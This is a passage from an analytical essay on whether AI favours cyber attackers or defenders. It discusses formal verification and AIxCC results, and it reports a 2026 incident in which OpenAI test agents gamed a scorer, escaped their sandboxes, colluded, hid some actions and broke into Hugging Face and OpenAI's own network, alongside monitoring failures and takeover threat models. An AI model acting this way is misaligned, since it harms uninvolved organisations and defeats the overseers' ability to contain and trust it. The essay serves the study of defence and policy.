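*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* recommends that defenders use AI to attack their own systems first. Bono thinks this would reduce the attacker's advantage without removing it. An attacker can change its method immediately, whereas a hospital has to fix each flaw it discovers without crashing its machines.

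### Many cheap attempts

A defense that stops 99% of attacks can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 1%, the defender would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents therefore do not need to be expert hackers. Attackers already accept many failures because each attempt costs them little, and AI lets them make more attempts at once.

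The formula exaggerates the danger when failures have a common cause. If a program has no flaw that a certain method can exploit, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of succeeding and a separate 5% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then at most 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, however many attempts it makes. The risk of being caught protects people well against a criminal who can go to prison, but less well against a rogue AI with thousands of copies, which might lose only one copy each time it is caught.

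### Proving that software is safe

Mathematical proof could give defenders a more lasting advantage. Programmers normally test software by running it on examples, but they cannot try every possible input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. *Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a precise written requirement, called a specification, on every possible input. A specification might require that the program never write to memory outside the area assigned to it. A separate, much simpler program can check each step of the proof.

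Engineers already use mathematical proofs to verify small, important pieces of software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its code does what its specification requires. CompCert, which translates programs into machine code, has a proof that the translated program does what the original does. But the work has been slow. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

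The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to base AI safety on such proofs. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People would therefore specify mathematically which actions a machine may take, and protected machines would act only with a proof that they were obeying those limits. The AI that wrote the program and the proof would not need to be trustworthy, because cheap and very reliable hardware would check its work. The proposal depends on AI making such proofs much easier to produce, which Tegmark and Omohundro expect.

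Mathematical proofs about software are one of the strongest replies to the claim that a far smarter attacker must always win. If a proof shows that no input can make a program reveal a password, even a superhuman AI cannot succeed with that particular attack. Defenders could also use an AI they did not trust to produce such proofs, which partly avoids the circularity objection to guardian AIs.

But the proof covers only what people wrote in the specification. Even if a bank proved that its software never transfers money without the correct password, a thief could still empty a customer's account by tricking her into revealing hers. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers described. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a weakness in how most modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. It let one program read another's secrets even when the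 software had no ordinary bugs. An attacker might also bribe an employee to replace the verified program.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend their claim beyond software, writing that people can also precisely model physical and social systems. This is much harder to believe. Suppose a machine that makes DNA has a proof that it will produce only sequences approved by a safety office. Even if the proof is correct, the office could approve a dangerous sequence, since nobody has a complete mathematical definition of "harmless to humans". Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. That may be true if only a proof counts as a guarantee, but a proof about the outside world is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses.

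Cost also limits who would benefit from formal verification soon. Murphy and Stone think it is realistic for some well-equipped companies, while most organizations depend on old software and have too few security staff. AI could make proofs cheap enough for everyone, but a hospital, for example, would still have to replace its current software.

### Where nobody can install a patch

Software is unusually favorable to defenders because one repair can protect millions of computers. To see whether other fields might follow the same pattern, Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce it:

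- Full protection at any one point makes an attack there fail.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, attackers can find points that defenders have left weak.
- An attack does serious damage if it succeeds at even one point, and fails if it succeeds at none.

Full protection against pathogens seems difficult, because an attacker can choose among many and a vaccine usually protects against only a few. Suppose AI cut the time needed to design either a pathogen or a vaccine to one day. The attacker would then only have to infect a few people, while the defenders would have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Equal gains in intelligence would probably help the attacker more, because design is a larger part of the attacker's work. The air filters that Vitalik Buterin proposes would avoid this race if people had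 already installed them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. It also warns that defensive research can speed up attacks, as when a tool for detecting software flaws helps criminals find them. So it matters which defensive tools people build. An air filter is almost no help to an attacker, whereas an AI that predicts which mutations would make a virus more dangerous could be as useful to a terrorist as to a vaccine designer.

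With missiles, growth on both sides may favor attackers indefinitely. If A missiles attack a ship that fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A).

If P is 90%, Q is 100%, and the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, ten missiles produce one hit and 1,000 produce 100. The ship would need 3,000 interceptors to reduce those 100 hits to one. It could not carry that many, and they would get in each other's way.

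Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drone swarms. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so enough of them might leave no gaps in the air around what they are protecting. If so, defenders would eventually gain from larger swarms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a RAND assessment that cheaper and more capable uncrewed systems may favor larger numbers of weapons, and therefore countries with the industry to produce them, though sophisticated weapons would still matter. This would put a rogue AI with no factories at a disadvantage, but it would help one that already ran a major country's industry. Drones are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a country can defend itself by attacking with them. In the 2024 interview, Buterin points out that Ukraine used them to destroy a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet cheaply,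 without having a navy.

Unlike biology, finance runs on software that can be repaired, but some financial transactions cannot be reversed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers banks whose AI agents all run on the same model, which becomes a more valuable target with each bank that joins. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, conclude that attackers have the advantage in rare failures that spread through the whole system and cannot be undone, such as an AI agent sending a huge batch of irrevocable payments to the wrong accounts.

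Like Bono, they find that detection has to keep up with the attacker. If the attacker's capability grows at a rate g each year and the defender discounts future costs at a rate r, the total cost of keeping pace is proportional to

1 ÷ (r − g).

With r at 10%, the cost is ten times as high when g is 9% as when it is zero. Once g reaches 10%, no finite budget is enough. But if the bank removes the agent's ability to send irrevocable payments, it pays once, and no attacker can misuse that ability, however intelligent the attacker becomes. The bank would also lose the ability's value, which could be large if customers want instant payments.

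Another of their models has no guaranteed safe phase. Defenders keep removing dangerous abilities while increasingly capable attackers find new ways to do harm. The danger either shrinks toward zero or grows without limit, depending partly on where each side starts. If this model is right, waiting for AI to become capable enough to favor defenders could be a serious mistake.

They are pessimistic about detection partly because they assume that nobody can review and stop the irreversible action in time. That assumption is reasonable for a payment that settles in a second, but less so for one that waits overnight for approval. They also stress that their numbers are illustrative. The paper makes a good case for removing dangerous abilities where possible, but does not show how likely a systemic failure is.

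### Finding out which phase a field is in

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* measures the balance in war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance can change as both sides spend more, so a single ratio is not enough. A better experiment would have one team attack a copy of a power company's network and another defend it, first with budgets of $1 million each and then with $10 million each. If attackers succeeded more often with the larger budgets, extra capability would still be helping them more than defenders.

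For software, researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two AI systems search the same program independently. One finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second system found half of the flaws that the first one found, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 100. Together they have found 80, leaving about 20. If the two systems tend to find the same flaws, however, this estimate will be too low.

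A large number of discovered flaws therefore means little without an estimate of the total. The 81 serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox would be excellent news if there had been 85 in total, and much less reassuring if there had been 8,000. It would be a more convincing sign of safety if a much stronger model found almost nothing in a program that older models had searched and engineers had repaired. Researchers would also need to compare how long users take to install a repair with how soon attackers exploit the flaw.

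In other fields, the most useful thing to measure would be whatever limits the defenders. In biology, that may be how long it takes to protect most people after the first infection, compared with how fast the disease spreads. With drones, it may be the cost of destroying one more drone compared with the cost of building it, measured for swarms of different sizes.

Past incidents are a poor guide to the rare failures that Nagaraj and Lee worry about. Most recorded attacks come from criminals seeking money, who have little reason to bring down the whole financial system, so a bank with an excellent record against them could still be helpless against an attacker who wanted to cause a collapse. Nagaraj and Lee recommend exercises that assume a disaster and work backward to its possible causes.

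## What AI has done for computer attack and defense so far

Computer security is the one field where AI attackers and AI defenders have already faced each other on a large scale. AI has made finding software flaws fast and cheap, but people still do much of the repair work. In one well-documented attack, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had ordered them to. Both companies and a small team of outside researchers have since published accounts of it.

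### Flaws found and flaws repaired

*SoK* (2026), an analysis of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, explains that teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The competition's results are unusually clear because the organizers planted flaws and knew how many there were to find. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the final contained 70 planted flaws. The systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA also published higher figures of 86% found and 68% patched. These seem to differ only because they are shares of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, instead of 70. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams had identified, but the systems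 patched 80% of the planted flaws they found (43 of 54). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found only 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

DARPA's other well-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task, which counts each success separately, whether a team demonstrated a flaw, patched it or correctly assessed a report about it. Together, the teams spent about $359,000 on computing and AI models, or roughly $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw found. One company would pay less than that per flaw, since seven teams were searching the same code, but finding and repairing a flaw from start to finish costs more than $152.

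The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all for Java. The sample is small, but it suggests that repair may be hardest in the old C software that most needs it.

Nobody was attacking these programs during the competition, and a patch that wins points still has to satisfy the people who maintain the software. DARPA therefore offered finalists a further $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. The finalists had found 83 flaws by the time this effort ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the full amount, it spent about $17,000 per flaw.

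Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, had an early success in 2024, when it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code had reached an official release, so users did not need to install a patch.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has worked on a much larger scale. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would withhold the model from general release and share it with organizations responsible for important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system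 and web browser.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of these flaws were still unpatched at the launch, and that Anthropic had not yet reported how many had been validated. The model had found the flaws during the previous month, so developers had had little time to fix them. They had already patched one of the most striking, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash machines remotely and had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

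By May 22 Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that progress used to be limited by finding flaws and was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. If each flaw takes an engineer three working days from first report to finished patch, 10,000 flaws will occupy about 130 engineers for a year. Microsoft can spare that many, but many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patched software into use.

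Sharing a model only with defenders gives them a head start until attackers get a similar one. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking ability of OpenAI's own. If so, how many flaws defenders have repaired by then matters more than how many they have found. In the terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, AI has raised defenders' chance of finding a flaw much faster than their chance of removing one.

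### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an AI agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products. It kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and did not intend them to reach the internet or each other. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

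None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the server between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

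According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded from its own records that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to over a thousand of the agents' transcripts, think the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

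Both accounts describe agents that were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to harm Hugging Face or escape human control. The attack is therefore weak evidence that AIs will turn against people, but much stronger evidence that an AI pursuing a trivial goal can do serious damage, as Yoshua Bengio had warned.

The agents' behavior also bears on Tom Davidson's hope that AIs would expose one another's plots. As the attack sped up, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because of the harm it might do, until another posted a go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline.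 Other agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

This is discouraging for Davidson's view but does not fully test it, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for reporting the others. Their agreement is also less surprising because they all came from one company and many were copies of the same model.

### How long it took to notice

OpenAI missed several warnings in the weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

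| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
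| July 5 | Staff found that an intruder had administrator control of the software server | They took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| July 19–20 | An alert revealed agents taking over part of OpenAI's own network | OpenAI stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

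OpenAI therefore took 11 days to notice that its agents were loose again, and the alert that finally led to an effective response concerned its own network. It learned almost by chance that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI had attacked it, OpenAI wrote to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already canceled because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's conference talk.

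The June 27 alert is the most troubling entry in the table. The monitoring tool detected the activity, and staff correctly traced it to the test but let it continue. Better detection would not have helped, because the staff did not treat the activity as an emergency. People who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, so they can easily dismiss a real breakout.

Hugging Face did better. The agents first got information out of its systems early on Saturday, July 11. The company's security team cut their network access on Monday, July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* puts the delay before detection at about three days, which seems slightly too long if counted from Saturday morning. The agents were much faster. They went from running code in one small part of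 the system to administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

### What the defenders' AI did

Hugging Face used AI both to notice the attack and to investigate it. Language models sort through the alerts from its security tools to separate real signals from daily noise, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with first flagging the break-in. But according to Noze's summary of the later, more detailed timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack and the system failed to raise their priority, so nobody put them together in time. Both accounts can be true if the AI connected the signals late. In that case, AI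 helped end the attack but did not come close to preventing it.

AI was more clearly useful after the attack. Hugging Face gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and the agents reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27, only two weeks after the attack ended. The attacker had disguised much of the traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that the fuller analysis recovered. A company that had stopped at the simple search might have left the rest in use.

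Supporters of open models can fairly cite Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 for this analysis after commercial models refused. The company itself drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. It said the refusals were no argument against safety measures on commercial models. Running a model locally would also avoid sending stolen credentials to an outside provider.

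OpenAI's products include a defensive AI that automatically reviews what agents are about to do. It might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI was not using it in these tests. After the attack, OpenAI ran the reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT.

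OpenAI ran these tests on its own safeguards, already knowing what had gone wrong. The hundredfold reduction may also overstate the benefit. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would have remained. A single agent found the credentials that let the others in, so seven might still have broken in somewhere, although Wijk and colleagues think that agents working alone could not have achieved some of what the group did. Still, the results suggest that fairly ordinary safeguards help against today's agents when a company turns them on.

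### What stopped the attack

Hugging Face's defenders deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. The recorded actions stopped when they cut off the agents' access, but the attack had already slowed considerably by then. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from July 11, 3,892 from July 12 and 1,130 from July 13. Wijk and colleagues explain that by the morning of July 12 many of the agents had reached the end of their test runs, including all the central coordinators the researchers identified. The remaining agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer.

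The activity continued on OpenAI's systems for another week. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of connected machines. The next day, staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that family of models by July 23, then found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29. OpenAI could do this because it owned the computers the agents ran on. If a rogue AI had copied itself elsewhere, defenders would first have to find it, and OpenAI's experience suggests that finding every copy can take over a week even inside one company.

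The agents did less damage than their access allowed. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests, according to the summary Schneier quotes. Noze reports that the agents were also able to change Hugging Face's source code, though the company's review found no unauthorized changes. Many AI developers download models and software from Hugging Face. An attacker targeting those developers could have done far more with the same access, so the damage was limited more by the agents' aims than by the defenses.

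Outsiders have checked only part of this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. The missed warnings in May and June and the slow response in July mostly fall outside that week, so readers depend on OpenAI's own account of them, which is more believable because it is fairly unflattering.

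### Why small organizations fall behind

Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers and hardware. A dental practice or a small-town water company is in a much worse position to defend itself, even if the large software makers use AI very well.

Part of the problem is slow patching. A software maker repairs a flaw once, but every customer then has to install the repair, and the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite suggests that most businesses have no policy of doing so quickly. Publishing a repair also tells attackers where the flaw was, since they can compare the old program with the new one. If a business installs updates every T days, and attackers need a days after each repair appears to build an attack from it, the business is exposed for an average of

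(T − a)² ÷ 2T

days per flaw, as long as a is less than T. Suppose a business updates its software every 30 days. If attackers need 20 days, it is exposed for about 1.7 days per flaw. If AI lets them do it in one day, it is exposed for 14 days, although nothing about the business has changed.

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a defensive program could temporarily increase the danger to slow organizations. Each of the thousands of repairs from Project Glasswing protects people who install it quickly, but also gives attackers a hint about how to attack those who haven't installed it. The business could reduce its risk cheaply by updating every week. By the same formula, its exposure to the faster attackers would then fall from 14 days to about 2.6, without any AI of its own.

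Updating more often doesn't help systems that no longer receive updates. A hospital may keep an expensive scanner for many years after the manufacturer stops supporting its software. AI can find flaws in that software as easily as in any other, but nobody is left to repair them. The hospital then has to pay for a new scanner or disconnect the old one from the network, which may make it harder to use.

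Small organizations also have less access to the best models. About 50 partners had Mythos Preview by May, and OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber in a similar way. Anthropic says millions of organizations and developers remain vulnerable and that the partners' methods should spread to them. It has released Claude Security, which scans software using its best publicly available models. That should help firms that write their own programs, but most small businesses only use programs that others have written. These businesses gain more when Microsoft or Apple uses a restricted model to repair software the businesses already own. The restrictions therefore hurt them less than one might expect, provided they install the repairs.

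Small companies would struggle most during an attack. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small company without a server full of expensive processors could have done the same analysis. Another replied that GLM 5.2 would run on four small machines at a tolerable price. If that is right, hardware may be less of an obstacle than staff. Somebody has to set up the model beforehand, keep the logs it needs and notice at any hour that something is wrong. Hugging Face lost a weekend even though it had people who could do this.

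### From these agents to a superhuman attacker

If agents at today's level can break out of a test and take over part of a well-staffed company's network, a far more capable AI could presumably do so too. But a defense's success against today's agents is only weak evidence that it would stop something much smarter. Even an excellent record for defensive AI over the next few years would therefore do little to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's objection.

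The July agents had weaknesses that a superhuman attacker might lack. Mexico Business News describes an assessment in which they repeated actions, issued incoherent commands, returned to finished work and often failed to hide what they were doing. They also got in one another's way, and OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. An attacker without these faults would have given defenders fewer signs of the attack and less time to piece them together.

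It might also leave less evidence behind. Investigators learned much of what they know from transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, where many agents openly discussed their cheating. But about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained actions that the agents had successfully disguised. All the cases were small, and in the ones the researchers saw, the agents tried to fool the scorer rather than people. An AI that tried to fool people, and was better at it, could make both the alarms and the later investigation unreliable.

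None of this shows that a superhuman AI would defeat every network, because the agents did not face especially good defenses. They used previously unknown flaws, but noze thinks ordinary mistakes did more to make the break-in serious. For example, a single stolen credential gave the agents control of several groups of machines because someone had given the account far too much power. Defensive AI could find and correct such mistakes before an attack. OpenAI now recommends that companies continuously attack their systems with their own AI agents and protect each important system with several independent controls. After a year of this, a network would be a much harder target than Hugging Face was.

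Researchers could measure how much harder defense becomes when attackers have better AI by staging mock attacks on a copied network, giving the attackers successively newer models while the defenders keep an older one. If the attackers succeeded 10% of the time with a model of the same generation as the defenders', 15% with the next and 20% with the one after that, defenders could hope to survive a moderate capability gap. If the rates were instead 10%, 40% and 90%, falling even a little behind would be dangerous.

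Such an experiment could still test a defense only against the best model available, not against stronger future attackers. The tests will also become more dangerous as the attackers improve. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of this kind of ability.

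## Whether defense can replace regulation

OpenAI owned a defensive AI that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but was not using it in the tests. A defense protects people only if someone builds it, pays for it and turns it on. Some people expect companies and their customers to do this without new laws. Others want to ban the most dangerous AI instead, and a third group wants both defenses and rules.

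### Three positions

The case for relying on defense is easiest to make in computer security. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He thinks defenders may also gain more from AI, because skilled attackers can already break into any organization they choose. He would let companies offer hacking abilities widely while monitoring customers for abuse, and he wants more open-weight releases. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues for focusing less on whether adversaries can ever get computing power and more on hardening and monitoring the AI systems people use. Naam adds that the proposed restrictions could lead to totalitarianism or concentrated power.

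These are good arguments about criminals using models like today's, but weaker ones about a leading company's own AI going rogue.

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants a ban because he sees no technical way for people to control AIs vastly more capable than they are. In Persuasion he quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". He also argues that even if a scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with an unsafe system. Countries that joined his ban would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter the rest.

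His point about the brilliant scientist is a strong argument against expecting a single company's breakthrough to keep everyone safe. A ban on superintelligence could make a guardian AI unnecessary. But it would leave Mythos and the current open-weight models in use, so a hospital would still need software repairs and backups to protect itself from criminals who used them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want both. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, they recommend four layers of protection, which the Hungarian news site Origo lists one by one:

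- *Alignment* makes an AI less inclined to do harm.
- *Control* limits what the AI can do if alignment fails, for example by keeping it off the internet and monitoring it.
- *Downstream defenses* protect the possible targets, often with AI of their own.
- *Resilience* means plans and backups for recovering from an attack that succeeds.

In the July attack, OpenAI's agents broke the rules, so alignment failed, and they escaped their sandboxes, so control failed too. Hugging Face's downstream defenses worked, but late. The company's resilience would have mattered much more if the agents had tried to destroy data.

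A criminal running an open-weight model will not bother with alignment or control, which leaves only downstream defenses and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think policy can strengthen all four of these layers. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves.

In May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* was warier of regulation. It set a high bar for measures that restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. One of its examples is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. It did not reject every restriction, and called export controls on chips a modest step. By September, the same writers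 admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their AI. This concession is important because a plan that leaves precautions to companies works only if the companies take them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason for combining defense with restrictions. It defines societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. For example, if a million people can use an AI to write convincing scam messages, a bank can reduce the damage by delaying large transfers to new accounts, even though the AI remains as capable and as widely available as before. Restrictions instead limit capability and spread. Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they propose adaptation as a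 complement to restrictions rather than a replacement. One of them, Markus Anderljung, also argues for restrictions in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, where he and Hazell expect limits on access to some capabilities to become increasingly necessary.

### Whether the defense will be ready in time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a dangerous capability first appears and when many people have it. She considers using this time more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the capability from spreading at all.

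Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defense. Let D be the time needed to deploy it, W the warning time before attackers can use the capability, and R any further delay that rules impose on them. The defense is ready if

D ≤ W + R.

The table applies this test with four months' warning, first without a rule and then with one that delays attackers by another year. The deployment times are illustrative.

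| Defense | Time to deploy | No rule | Rule that adds 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3 months | Ready, 1 month to spare | Ready, 13 months to spare |
| New hospital network | 12 months | 8 months late | Ready, 4 months to spare |
| Air filters in most buildings | 5 years | 56 months late | 44 months late |

The rule makes the most difference to the hospital network, which would not be ready in time without it. The repair would be ready in time either way. The air filters would still be years late, but with the rule people would be exposed for one year less.

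Four months is a plausible warning time for a capability that spreads through open-weight models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models, most of them open, score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. But defenders lose part of that time if they are slow to notice what a new model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that models have become better at telling tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting from normal operation, to help policymakers notice trouble earlier.

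Repairs can also arrive faster than people can install them. In late October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that the month became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency responders were strained. He takes this as a sign that the system is working, but expects the surge in disclosures to take a long time to level off. If a hospital can install 20 repairs a month and 120 arrive at once, a third will still be uninstalled after four months, even if each would take only a few days on its own.

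Rules also take time to prepare. *Radical Optionality* argues that building institutions able to govern transformative AI will take years, so governments need to start before it arrives. A licensing agency that needs two years to hire staff adds nothing to a four-month buffer. Governments face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

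Defenders may have no warning time if the frontier system is itself the adversary. The model is already running on its developer's computers, so nobody has to copy it or wait for it to get cheaper, and a rule that delays its public release would not delay an attack. An article in Lawfare criticizes current American policy partly because a policy aimed at deployment does not address the risks from models that companies use internally. A rule would gain time only if it applied before training or internal use, as Miotti's ban and Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

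If an AI escaped human control, defenders would have only what they had already built. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research addresses what to do after such an escape, and proposes planning for both response and resilience. Response means containing and neutralizing the AI, which can begin after it escapes. Resilience comes from infrastructure and institutions that people have to prepare in advance.

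Whether defense can replace regulation depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks an uncontrolled swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He therefore says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that we should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough that people can stop AI development later if they need to. If his date is right, even a one-year defense project started today could finish too late, but if the danger comes several years later, many more defenses could be ready without regulation.

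### Why markets may supply too little defense

Supporters of defense without regulation can argue that companies already have good reasons to protect themselves, since a bank that loses its customers' money will soon lose their business. But much of the benefit of defense goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose a water company could spend $100,000 to fix a flaw in software that it replaces every year. The flaw causes expected losses of $40,000 a year for the company and another $300,000 for the town. The repair is worth more than three times its cost, but the company would lose $60,000 by making it.

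Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Liability would help by making them pay for that harm. But a company with $1 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so it has little more financial reason to prevent a disaster that ruins a country than one that only bankrupts the company.

Insurance does not solve this problem either. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the economic approach to security has kept everyday losses manageable, but that markets are notoriously bad at pricing rare catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has declined since 2022 to cover severe government-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb.

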